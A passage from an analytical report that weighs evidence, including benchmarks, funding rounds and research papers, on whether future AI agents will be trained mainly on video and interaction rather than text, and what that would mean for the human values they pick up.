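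Nvidia's Cosmos models generate video, including video of robots. Assran and colleagues say an early 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 20 million hours of video, many times more than V-JEPA 2 was.

### Where the goals and rewards come from

V-JEPA 2-AC's cost function measures only the distance to a goal picture, so it includes neither text nor anything about what people value. Assran and colleagues see the need for pictures as a limitation. They expect that people would often find it more natural to instruct a robot in words, and they suggest connecting such planners to language models.

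Dreamer 4 receives its goal as a numerical code for one of 20 tasks. The reward comes from events the game recorded, such as obtaining an item, and part of the network learns to predict this reward. Hafner and colleagues note that they could easily have used written task descriptions instead, so the lack of text here is partly a matter of convenience.

Dreamer 4 also keeps some human habits by a route that doesn't involve language. Before it practises in the world model, it learns to imitate the human players, and the researchers save a frozen copy of the imitator. They then train the agent to lower this score:

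L = ½·M₋[ln π(a|s)] − ½·M₊[ln π(a|s)] + 0.3·M[KL(π ‖ π₀)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and π₀ is the frozen imitator. M₋ is the average over steps that turned out worse than the agent's estimate, M₊ is the average over steps that turned out better, and M is the average over all steps. The first two terms make actions that did worse than estimated less likely and actions that did better more likely. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the agent behaves exactly like the imitator and grows as their behavior diverges, especially when the agent takes actions that the human players almost never took.

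This kind of penalty might stop a household robot from pushing a child aside, but Byrnes worried that it would also stop an agent from becoming capable. In Minecraft, practice in the world model still raised success rates above those of imitation alone, and by more on the harder tasks. But the habits involved were ways of mining and making tools, which have little to do with decency, and human recordings already showed how to do most of the work.

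SIMA 2 gets its goals as written instructions. In part of its training, code rewarded it for completing a task or answering a question correctly. To have the agent teach itself an unfamiliar game, the SIMA Team used Gemini to propose tasks and rate videos of the attempts from 0 to 100 against a written rubric, with 50 counting as success. They adjusted the rubric until the ratings matched human preferences on a small set of examples. Ratings like these could pass on the value biases that Christian and colleagues found in reward models.

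### Who breaks the task into steps

SIMA 2 can reason in words before it acts. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it first wrote that the target was the red house down the street. The SIMA Team also paired it with a larger Gemini model that processed recent video, gave SIMA 2 instructions at intervals and kept a written summary as memory. Together, the two models built a campfire by following a diagram.

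The text-light systems do no such reasoning, and people broke their longer tasks into steps beforehand. The robot planner worked through a series of pictures, and Dreamer 4 followed a fixed list of tasks that led towards a diamond. Assran and colleagues explain that planning further ahead is difficult because prediction errors build up with each step and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

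Google DeepMind used language models to produce longer sequences of events in Genie 4. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the simulated scene, splits a task into steps, checks whether each step succeeded, and changes the plan if a user intervenes. In a robotics experiment, the more powerful Gemini 4 Argon wrote a plan and passed each step to Genie 4 as a caption while the scene was being generated. The demonstration showed a humanoid robot, Apptronik's Apollo, playing draughts, according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026).

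Google DeepMind calls such combinations "hybrid world models" and considers them a promising direction, according to a post quoted by The Indian Express. With this arrangement, words now reach Genie 4 through the user's description, live edits, Gemini's plan and Gemini's checks. Whether keeping language in control makes a system safer is a separate question.

### Results and range of tasks

The table lists the systems with the result that says most about each. Gemini 4 Argon stands for the language-model agents of late 2026.

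| System and role | Training data | Text at run time | Main result | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC, planner | Over 1 million hours of video without captions; under 62 hours of robot recordings | None; goal pictures | Picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials, a box in 65% | Moving objects on a table |
| Dreamer 4, agent trained in its own world model | 2,541 hours of Minecraft video with actions | None; task codes | Iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long games, diamond in 0.7% | 20 tasks in one game |
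| Octo, robot policy without a world model | Over 1 million robot recordings | None in this test; goal pictures | Same test as V-JEPA 2-AC: cup 15%, box 10% | Moving objects on a table |
| Early Cosmos, tested as a planner | 20 million hours of video, then robot recordings | None in this test; goal pictures | Cup 0%, box 0% | Moving objects on a table |
| Cosmos 3, video generator | Video; amount not given in the benchmark's results | An instruction and a first frame | 4.93 out of 7 for physical plausibility and following instructions | Videos of ten kinds of robot task |
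| SIMA 2, language-model agent | Gemini's pretraining data plus gameplay; hours not given | Instructions, reasoning and dialogue | About double the success rate of SIMA 1 | Many 3D games, some of them new to it |
| Genie 3, simulator | Not given at launch | Scene description and typed events | Scenes that stay consistent for a few minutes | Very many scenes, few possible actions |
| Genie 4, simulator with Gemini models | Not given on its product page | Description, live edits, plans and checks | More realistic scenes, with sound and speech | Very many scenes |
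| Gemini 4 Argon, language-model agent | Not given on the Genie 4 page | Task and plan, both in words | Planned the simulated robot's game; no success rate | General-purpose |

V-JEPA 2-AC's 80% success rate was far above the 15% of Octo, a vision-language-action model, which is a network that turns camera images and a goal directly into robot movements. Each percentage rests on 20 trials across two laboratories, so V-JEPA 2-AC's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, but the gap is still far too large to be luck. Octo dates from 2024 and learned mostly from robot recordings, so the comparison is weak evidence about newer robot policies built on large language models. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked throughout, and V-JEPA 2-AC's planner grasped a box in only 25% of trials.

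Cosmos did badly in the same tests, despite training on far more video. It took 4 minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed a pick-and-place task. Nvidia hadn't built it mainly for this purpose, and Assran and colleagues believe they were the first to report using it to control a robot. The newer Cosmos 3 ranked eighth of 13 models in the benchmark by Chu and colleagues. It scored 0.89 out of 1 for following the instruction but only about 0.57 for whether objects moved in response to real contact and support. In a typical failure of this kind, an object rises while the gripper closes on empty air.

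All 13 models scored lowest on contact and support. Even these scores came partly from text, because Chu and colleagues trained their automatic judge on human ratings with written explanations, most of which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had drafted. GPT-6 Astra judged the videos worse than the model they trained, so one of the leading language models of late 2026 still missed some physical errors that people can see.

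Dreamer 4 provides a cleaner comparison with a model that had learned from text. Hafner and colleagues trained Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on words and images, to imitate the same Minecraft players. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games, compared with Dreamer 4's 29%. Part of the difference came from Dreamer 4's practice in its world model, and the Gemma agent had no equivalent. But when both systems learned only by imitation, the one built on the world model still did better, even though Gemma 3 had used much more data and computation in pretraining. Within this one game, then, learning to predict video was better preparation for acting than pretraining on text and images.

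Human recordings aren't essential either. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced an earlier Dreamer that learned to find diamonds from scratch, without human data. It practised in the real game for 100 million steps, which would be slow and dangerous for a robot in a house.

V-JEPA 2 also learned something about human behaviour from video. Assran and colleagues trained a small add-on network on labelled clips, then tested whether the model could predict what a cook would do one second later. Averaged over the types of action, the correct action was among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system, which uses a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The test covers only 45 kitchens and a fixed list of actions, and accuracy falls for predictions further ahead.

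SIMA 2 is the only agent here with measured results across many different environments, including some it had never trained on. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, learned language only from the descriptions attached to its gameplay. Neither agent had trained on Minecraft, where SIMA 1 completed two of 50 kinds of task and SIMA 2 completed 26. The SIMA Team credits much of the gain to the general knowledge of Gemini, SIMA 2's base model, which probably includes a good deal about Minecraft. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text, because SIMA 2 also had reinforcement learning and a larger base model. Dreamer 4 needed 2,541 hours of Minecraft to play the game well, but it progressed much further in the game, so the two results measure different abilities.

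Learning from text isn't enough to make a model act well, though. Without the gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the game tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. But the gameplay training also made SIMA 2 score 8% lower than the original model on programming problems, 15% lower on a mathematics competition and 20% lower on difficult science questions. The SIMA Team call these losses minor, which understates the drop in science.

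Even so, one network can play an unfamiliar Viking survival game and answer science questions, and neither V-JEPA 2-AC nor Dreamer 4 comes close to that. V-JEPA 2 could answer questions about videos only after Meta connected it to a language model. The evidence supports the claim that text-light systems can compete in a domain they have trained on, but it includes no example of one competing across many domains. This doesn't prove that they can't, because none of these developers has trained a text-light agent on a comparable variety of tasks with comparable resources.

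The simulators are also limited as a way to train agents more broadly. Hafner and colleagues point out that Genie 3 lets an agent move the camera and press a single general-purpose button, which is too little for a game like Minecraft. SIMA 2 navigated Genie 3's realistic streets and landscapes, but the SIMA Team present this as a demonstration and give no success rate. Genie 4 produces better scenes, but not longer ones. The Indian Express reported up to two minutes of consistency at launch, while Mynavi News put continuous use at about one minute in November, compared with up to three minutes for Genie 3. An agent would need much longer simulations to learn how people respond to being let down or misled.

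## What the money spent on world models does and does not show

Developers may overcome some of these limits if they have enough money. Between 2024 and 2026, investors put about $3.7 billion into nine funding rounds for start-ups working on world models, and two large companies agreed to buy such start-ups for more than $15 billion in total. These sums are weak evidence for the likelihood premise, because most of the money went to companies with other aims, and investors can back text-light agents without thinking the agents will probably succeed.

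### The main deals

AMI Labs is the clearest bet against language models. LeCun founded it after leaving Meta in November 2025. Its seed round (a start-up's first large investment) raised $1.03 billion (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). The round was the largest of its kind in European history and valued the company at $3.5 billion before the new money (Observer, *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round*, 2026). The company had about a dozen employees at the time (The Decoder, *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*).

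Fei-Fei Li, known for the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, co-founded World Labs in 2024. The company raised $230 million within four months, according to The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs*, and another $1 billion in February 2026. In September, the chipmaker AMD announced that it would buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares. The deal closed on 13 November, and AMD issued 14,978,322 new shares, worth about $8.0 billion at that day's price, according to Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026).

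Amazon signed an agreement on 23 November to buy Decart, which makes video and simulation models. Globes' *Amazon or Anthropic* reports that the deal should close in January if regulators approve. Amazon hasn't disclosed the price. PYMNTS's *Amazon Acquires Tech and Staff From AI Startup Decart* (2026) attributes the $7.5 billion figure to Bloomberg's unnamed sources and to the Financial Times.

| Date | Company | Amount | Investor or buyer | Stated purpose |
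|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | World Labs | $230 million | Andreessen Horowitz, NEA and others | Models that perceive and interact with 3D environments |
| 2024 | Covariant | Not disclosed | Amazon (licence and hiring of staff) | Safer and more adaptable warehouse robots |
| October 2025 | General Intuition | $134 million | – | – |
| February 2026 | World Labs | $1 billion | Autodesk, Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia, AMD | Storytelling, creativity, robotics, science |
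| March 2026 | AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | Cathay Innovation, Bezos Expeditions, Nvidia and others | AI that understands the physical world and plans |
| March 2026 | Rhoda AI | $450 million | Khosla Ventures, Temasek and others | Robots that work outside the laboratory |
| April 2026 | Sereact | $110 million | – | A "robotic brain" for warehouses |
| May 2026 | Decart | $300 million | Radical Ventures, Nvidia and others | Live video editing; simulators for robots and cars |
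| June 2026 | Odyssey | $310 million | Amazon, Nvidia, AMD and others | Simulating the physical world in 3D |
| September 2026, closed in November | World Labs | $8.2 billion in shares | AMD | Insight into AI workloads, to guide AMD's products |
| November 2026, not yet closed | Decart | $7.5 billion (reported) | Amazon | Custom chips and faster running of AI models |
| November 2026 | Embo | $110 million | Khosla Ventures, DST Global, Nvidia and others | Humanoid robots that cope with unfamiliar situations |

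The funding rounds totaled $230 million in 2024, $134 million in 2025 and $3.3 billion in 2026. The growth is probably real, since two companies raised about $1 billion each within a few weeks, but the totals overstate it because more companies used the term "world model" in 2026. The Decoder's *Amazon acqui-hires Covariant for foundational robotics models and key AI talent* describes Covariant's software for warehouse robots without mentioning world models. Two years later Sereact, which also works on warehouse robots, announced that its system adds a world model to a vision-language-action model.

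Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Meta don't publish separate budgets for world models. Google DeepMind's projects, which include the Genie simulators and Dreamer 4, have several aims. Nvidia gives away its Cosmos models and makes its money from the chips that run such models. Meta produced V-JEPA 2 but has since moved towards language models. *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025) describes this shift as a strategic pivot that coincided with LeCun's departure, and reports that Meta would work with his start-up but not invest in it. Meta may still fund world models, but it knew LeCun's research programme better than any outside investor and chose not to make it the company's main focus.

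### What the money is for

The next table sorts the nine funding rounds by each company's main aim.

| Aim | Companies | Total raised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media and games | World Labs | $1.23 billion | 33% |
| Simulators for training or testing other agents | Decart, Odyssey | $0.61 billion | 17% |
| Robot control | Rhoda AI, Sereact, Embo | $0.67 billion | 18% |
| Replacing language models as the route to general intelligence | AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | 28% |
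| Not sorted | General Intuition | $0.13 billion | 4% |

Robot control and replacing language models account for $1.7 billion, or about 46% of the money. Only these two aims require an agent that acts using a world model, so the rest provides little evidence about the likelihood premise.

Some of these companies could be classified differently. World Labs' first product, Marble, generates 3D scenes from pictures or text, and The Decoder's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises one billion dollars for "spatial intelligence"* reports that the design-software company Autodesk supplied $200 million of the February round. World Labs also planned to expand into robotics. Counting the whole round as robot control would raise the share to 73%, but Infobae describes the robotics work as technology for teaching robots in simulation, which belongs with the simulators. Decart could equally well be counted as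 media, because one of its two main products edits live video, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon in talks to buy AI start-up Decart for around US$7 billion*. Including Runway, a video-generation company that also works on world models, would add to the media total and lower the share for agents.

One very large deal could reverse this pattern. *Sereact Raises $110 Million to Scale AI Robotic Brain* (PYMNTS, April 2026) mentioned a report that Jeff Bezos was working on a $10 billion funding deal for Project Prometheus, his effort to build AI for the physical world. If the deal closed and all the money went to controlling machines, the share would be 86%.

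Even the $1.7 billion isn't all for text-light agents. Sereact's system is built on a vision-language-action model, so it is closer to a hybrid. Rhoda AI trains its models on hundreds of millions of internet videos, then on smaller amounts of robot data. Evertiq's *Rhoda raises $450 million to advance robotic intelligence* (2026) describes a loop in which the system predicts the next moments as video, converts the prediction into movements, and looks again every few hundred milliseconds. The system doesn't appear to compare the results of different actions, as a planner would. If it doesn't, it is closer to an imitative learner, and it might pick up some habits from the people in its videos.

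Embo looks more like the agents in question. Playtech's *NVIDIA investește într-un startup care a atras 110 milioane de dolari* (2026) reports that Embo plans to train on internet video, let robots practise in scenarios the model generates, and improve the robots by reinforcement learning. It also reports that Embo hasn't yet shown that its system works reliably in the real world. Without Sereact, the total is $1.59 billion, or 43% of the funding. That is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, because Rhoda AI and Embo could still use language models to set their robots' goals.

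The two acquisitions are harder to interpret, so the table leaves them out. Adding them would count some money twice, because the price of World Labs included any cash left from its earlier funding rounds. The buyers' stated purposes also concern chips. CNA's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet* reports that AMD expects the research to guide its plans for hardware, software and systems. The analyst Patrick Moorhead, quoted in Financial Express' *‘Godmother of AI’ is now AMD’s chief scientist*, called the deal "a talent and model-insight buy, not a revenue play". Amazon's announcement emphasises custom chips and getting more out of them, and lists large language models among the systems that will benefit. Counting all $7.5 billion as a bet on world models would therefore include some investment in running language models more cheaply.

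### The comparison with language models

After first-quarter earnings, the Financial Times put the planned 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, or nearly $2 billion a day. The nine rounds together equal less than two days of that spending, and AMI Labs' seed round equals about half a day.

The comparison gives a sense of scale but is unfair in several ways. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and equipment, while a start-up's funding round also has to cover salaries, usually over several years. The AI work in the four companies' data centres is mainly for language models, but the data centres also run search, advertising and ordinary cloud services. Google DeepMind and Meta train their world models on equipment bought with such money, so some of the $725 billion should count as spending on world models. Start-ups that rent computers from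 these companies also help to pay for the equipment.

Anthropic's funding is a better comparison because it is also equity investment in a company that develops models. Globes reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. That round was 63 times the size of AMI Labs' and nearly 18 times the total of all nine world-model rounds. The comparison is still imperfect because Anthropic's investors were buying part of a business with large revenues, while AMI Labs had no product. It does show where investors think money can be made now, which may differ from where they think AI will be in ten years.

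### From money to likelihood

An investor doesn't have to think that a bet will probably pay off. After its seed round, AMI Labs was worth about $4.5 billion on paper. Suppose that replacing language models would make it worth as much as Anthropic was in May, and that it would otherwise be worth nothing. An investor would break even on average if the chance of success were

p = 4.53 / 965 ≈ 0.5%

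Investors want to do more than break even, because they may wait many years and later rounds will shrink their share of the company. If they wanted ten times their money back on average, the required chance of success would be about 5%. If many of them had put the chance at 20%, they would probably have bid the price much higher. This rough calculation suggests that most investors could have accepted the valuation while expecting AMI Labs to fail at its main aim.

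Investors can also make money even if that aim isn't met. World Labs was reportedly in talks at a valuation of around $5 billion early in 2026, and AMD agreed to pay $8.2 billion for it later that year. Its investors did well although language models remained dominant. Allowing for outcomes like this would lower the 5% figure.

The largest backers of world models have also invested in language-model companies. Nvidia invested in AMI Labs, World Labs, Decart, Odyssey and Embo, but it had also committed up to $10 billion to Anthropic, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Amazon negociam investimento de US$ 10 bi* (2025). That commitment is more than twice the total of all nine rounds. Amazon, which backed Odyssey, had put at least $8 billion into Anthropic. Both companies can profit from a start-up's computing bills even if its research fails. Odyssey, for example, uses Amazon as its preferred cloud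 provider and runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, according to The Decoder's *Amazon, Nvidia, and AMD bet $310 million on AI startup*.

Funding is an even weaker signal because the term "world model" has become fashionable. When AMI Labs announced its round, its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise money. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) reports that, three months later, LeCun said the term was quickly becoming a buzzword and Li called it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI". All three have an interest in distinguishing their work from that of imitators, but they also benefit from the enthusiasm, so their scepticism about the label is worth taking seriously.

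A forecaster could weigh this evidence by estimating how much more likely the funding would be if text-light agents were going to succeed than if they weren't. Suppose, for illustration, that investors would have provided this much money with a probability of 60% if the agents were going to succeed and 40% if they weren't. The funding would then be 1.5 times as likely if the agents were going to succeed, and a forecaster who had given them a 10% chance of success should raise it to about 14%. The real ratio should be fairly close to 1 in a market as eager as this one.

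A high valuation also doesn't mean that anyone has trained a large model. AMD bought World Labs by issuing shares to its previous owners, which gave the research team no cash for training, though AMD may well give the team generous access to chips. The amount of computation developers use to train agents on little text would be much better evidence, especially if a leading language-model company started moving a large share of its computers to that work.

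The funding makes a serious attempt to build agents trained on little text more likely. LeBrun describes AMI Labs as a project that starts with fundamental research and won't have a product in three months. A billion dollars lets a small team work for years without one. If lack of resources is the main thing that has held these agents back, that should become clear in the next few years. AMI Labs is therefore an obvious company to approach about early access for outside researchers.

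### The researchers' records

The best reply to this scepticism is that the people leading this work know the field unusually well. In the late 1980s LeCun built the convolutional neural network, which is still used in phone cameras and medical scans (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Embo's team includes people who worked at Google DeepMind, at Meta and on Nvidia's Cosmos, according to *Стартап Embo собрал $110 млн на создание «ИИ-мозга» для роботов* (2026).

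Researchers' careers are also better evidence than investors' money, because a career is harder to hedge. Nvidia can own shares in both AMI Labs and Anthropic, but LeCun can't easily run two research programmes that contradict each other. He gave up a senior post at one of the richest companies in the world to work on world models.

Still, few prominent researchers are betting that world models will replace language models. Li's company mostly generates scenes, which could be valuable even if language-model agents remain in the lead. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, regards world models as a key step towards general AI, but his company is combining them with Gemini. LeCun and the colleagues who joined him are the main well-known advocates of replacing language models, and researchers with comparable records are building language models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. LeCun's record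 is a good reason to examine his technical argument carefully, and the size of his seed round adds little to that reason.

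## How likely it is that leading agents will be trained mainly on video and interaction

LeCun thinks text describes too little of the world for a system trained on it to reach human-level intelligence. Dina reports that in July 2026 he explained to a summit audience why he considers large language models a dead end. If he is right, other agents will eventually overtake today's leading ones. For the report's premise to hold, those new agents would also have to be trained on little text, and the change would have to come before the agents that matter most for risk are built.

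### Two probabilities

The chance that the agents that matter most for risk will be text-light is a product:

P = D × R

D is the chance that, by the time those agents arrive, the leading agents no longer have a core pretrained mainly on text. R is the chance that, if this displacement happens, the replacement is trained on little text.

Whether a hybrid agent counts as displacing language models depends on which part does the planning. If a language model plans and a video simulator only shows it the likely results, as in Google DeepMind's work with Genie 4, the core is still a language model. A planner trained on video that takes its goals from a language model would count as displacement, but the system wouldn't be text-light because it would still include a language model.

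Treating D and R separately helps because much of the evidence bears on only one of them. If language models stopped improving, D would rise. But developers might respond by training one large network on text, video and actions together, and R would then be low.

### What a child sees and what a language model reads

LeCun has compared the data that reach a small child's eyes with the text used to train a language model at least twice, using quite different numbers. Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’* quotes the version he posted in December 2023, and IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reports his November 2026 version.

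| | 2023 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Child's age | 2 years | 4 years |
| Time awake | 32 million seconds | 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds |
| Data through the optic nerves | 20 million bytes a second | 2 million bytes a second |
| Total visual data | About 600 TB | About 115 TB |
| Text for a language model | 10 trillion tokens, 20 TB | 20–30 trillion tokens, 60–90 TB |
| Visual data divided by text | 30 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

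In the 2026 version, LeCun rounds both the child's visual data and the language model's training data to about 100 TB. The child's advantage has shrunk from a factor of 30 to less than 2, mostly because he now assumes a tenth of the data rate for the eyes. His conclusion is the same, but in 2023 he based it on the child having far more data than a language model. He now argues that, from about the same amount of data, the child gains a grasp of physical objects and causes that the model lacks.

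But the number of bytes in a signal is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on how much data AI systems need, estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. At LeCun's 3 bytes per token, that is 600 million bytes, which the optic nerves deliver in five minutes. By this measure, a child takes in as much from staring at a wall for five minutes as from all the language they hear and read before adulthood.

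LeCun's answer is that video is more instructive because it is redundant. He is partly right, because a model that learns by prediction needs data in which one part gives information about another, and it could learn nothing from any amount of pure noise. But redundancy also means that most of the bytes repeat what the model already knows. A model that has seen a few thousand cups fall learns very little from seeing another.

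People who are blind from birth learn to reason, plan and run their lives, which suggests that the volume of data coming through the eyes isn't what makes people intelligent. But they still have touch, hearing and the ability to act, so their example doesn't show that text alone would be enough.

Existing video models also count against the argument. V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times what a four-year-old has seen, and the early Cosmos model on 20 million hours, about 1,250 times, yet neither handles objects nearly as well as a four-year-old. LeCun could reply that these models were trained on clips somebody else had filmed, while a child chooses where to look and sees the results of its own actions. That seems right, but then the models lack interaction, or a better way of learning, and more video wouldn't supply either.

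The essay's comparison suggests that a better way of learning exists. Developers train their leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as many as a person encounters by adulthood. People evidently learn from language far more efficiently than these models do, even allowing for what they learn through their senses. Anyone who worked out how people do this could overtake today's systems, which is a reason to raise D. But a more efficient learner would also learn more from text, so the comparison is no reason to raise R.

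### Learning from experience

Leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton made the best-known case for training on interaction in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that developers have nearly used up the high-quality human data in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people know. Future agents would instead learn mostly from their own actions over long periods. Their rewards would depend on measurable results, such as a user's exam scores or resting heart rate, rather than a person's opinion of whether an action looks good.

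Their main example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning, or about a thousand of its own for every human one.

If Silver and Sutton's prediction is right, interaction will provide most of the training. But interaction doesn't have to involve video or replace pretraining on text. AlphaProof itself used a pretrained language model. Today's language-model agents already learn by reinforcement from running code and checking answers, and more of this would fit the prediction without replacing text pretraining. An agent pretrained on text and then given a thousand times more experience would still be a language-model agent, but its value prior might have weakened, which is the problem Byrnes raises about reinforcement learning.

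Training on experience gathered in pursuit of a goal can also produce a poor world model. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a theorem by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero. Under the theorem, a JEPA recovers the true variables behind what it observes, such as an object's position and speed, if those variables follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and the data cover the possible states evenly. Under the same conditions, planning in the learned representation gives the same actions as planning with the true variables.

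The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they sampled the arm's positions evenly, the model recovered the joint angles almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.95. When the data came from an agent trained to reach goals, R² never went above 0.5, because the agent kept to a narrow range of positions. An agent that learns from its own experience would produce similarly narrow data unless its developers made it explore. The theorem is still a step forward for LeCun's programme, since it shows what kind of data a planner needs. Making an agent explore is plausible in a simulator, though much more expensive in a real kitchen.

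### Byrnes's forecast

Byrnes expects a bigger break with today's methods. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he predicts that the most powerful AI will come from an algorithm like the human brain's and will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years". He doesn't think language models will ever become artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that could, for example, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

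His main argument is that the brain shows a better algorithm is possible. The human cortex is a fairly uniform learning system, the plan for the whole brain fits in a small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. People used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets, without anybody redesigning it for each task. From this he infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models don't have and researchers haven't found.

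The argument supports the existence of such an algorithm better than it supports the forecast that it will displace language models, which also requires somebody to find the algorithm before language models become the agents to worry about. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom arrive in a sudden breakthrough that could have come years earlier, though he cites wheels on suitcases as an exception. He says he won't argue in that piece for his belief that language models will not scale to superintelligence. He estimates that more than 95% of the people who work on AI safety and governance see language models as on a continuous path to it.

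His position is more favourable to R. A brain-like agent would start from random settings and learn by reward and planning, and nothing in its design would make it copy what people write. It would probably still read a great deal. If human text made up most of its data, it would fall outside the strict definition of text-light, but it makes sense to count it towards R because, like a text-light agent, it would lack the value prior.

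A commenter on the essay disagrees, arguing that early versions of a new kind of AI would be weak, so developers would combine them with language models to get useful results sooner. The commenter adds that almost any method allows some mixing of imitation with reinforcement learning, and points to chess and Go, where programs took many years to pass through the human range and copying human play worked quite well along the way. Even if something very different from language models takes over, the commenter thinks it is less than 50% likely to be brain-like AGI. Byrnes replies that imitation is the wrong picture of how brains learn. Deaf children in Nicaragua, for example, created a grammatical language that nobody had taught them, which a language model trained on no grammatical text would never do. This is a good point about brains, but it doesn't settle whether developers will add imitation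 to a half-working system when doing so would make it more useful that year.

### The October 2026 paper

On 29 October 2026, two researchers at AMI Labs released the result that LeCun's supporters now cite most readily. In *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d’un LLM*, Cadot (2026) summarises the claim that a small model trained on good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. The size ratio is correct, but whether the small model's picture is better depends on what the experiment measured.

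Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, start from a conjecture that models trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, converge on the same representation of the world as they grow. They prove a version of it for JEPAs. Let z be a state of the world, gₘ(z) the way that state appears in medium m (a photograph, say, or a caption), and fₘ the encoder trained on that medium. Then

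fₘ(gₘ(z)) = Qₘ h(z)

where h is a single representation that all the media share and Qₘ is a rotation, which turns the whole space without changing any distances. The proof assumes that every observation fully determines the state of the world. As the researchers acknowledge, real media lose information, and a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows.

The theorem also requires the right training pairs. This kind of JEPA learns to give similar representations to two inputs that its developers have paired. The inputs should be two observations of one scene, such as two people's captions for the same photograph. Two damaged copies of one observation make a bad pair. For example, two copies of a caption with different words missing share its wording as well as its subject, so the encoder uses some of its capacity on wording. Balestriero and LeCun argue that predicting the next word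 has a similar flaw, because the beginning and end of a document share an author's style.

To test this, they trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters on the text attached to 940 million web images, about 116 billion tokens. They compared it with the vision model DINOv2 on 1,024 pairs of images and captions. For each pair, they found the image's ten nearest neighbours according to DINOv2 and the caption's ten nearest neighbours according to the text encoder, and counted how many appeared in both lists.

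| Text model | Parameters | Average number of shared neighbours, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA trained on good pairs | 109 million | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, a language model | 72 billion | 1.54 |
| Llama-3-70B, a language model | 70 billion | 1.51 |
| Same small encoder, predicting the next word | 109 million | 1.11 |
| Same small encoder, trained on bad pairs | 109 million | 0.88 |
| Chance | – | 0.1 |

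The gap between the three small encoders is the most informative result because they read the same texts. Training on good pairs also took 42 times fewer samples than next-word prediction to reach the same score. The advantage over the large language models is less certain. One of the four training runs with good pairs, which used a different setting, scored only 1.21. The researchers also tuned their settings only for good pairs, and both large models date from 2024.

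The experiment provides little evidence about whether developers will move away from text, because the winning model was trained only on text. It learned what scenes have in common by reading several descriptions of each. A language model connected to a vision system wrote two of the three texts for each image, and when the researchers replaced these with a plain paraphrase in a smaller test, the score fell from 1.07 to 0.60. The result therefore supports a different way of training on text, in which language models help prepare the data.

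The model also didn't act or plan. Balestriero and LeCun note that their theory doesn't cover the JEPAs used as world models, which predict one representation from another, often given an action. The paper is modest evidence for a higher D, since it suggests that next-word prediction is an inefficient way to learn how things look.

If anything, it lowers R. The researchers connected vision models to a language model with one linear map, fitted on about 30,000 captioned photographs, and the combination could describe new images. It could also describe videos, although none of its parts had been trained on video. If language is this easy to add, developers have less reason to do without it.

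### Why text may stay

Language-model agents have improved quickly while critics predicted that their progress would stall. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates the length of the longest task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long it would take a skilled person. In January 2026 it estimated 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. In May it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. A correction in March lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, which is small compared with the growth.

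These are mostly software tasks, where training on text helps most, so LeCun could accept the figures and still expect language models to struggle in the physical world. The evidence there is mixed. SIMA 2 made progress in Minecraft without training on it, but GPT-6 Astra missed physical errors that people could see in robot videos. Still, a language model could remain the core of an agent without understanding contact forces if it can call on a simulator or robot policy that handles them.

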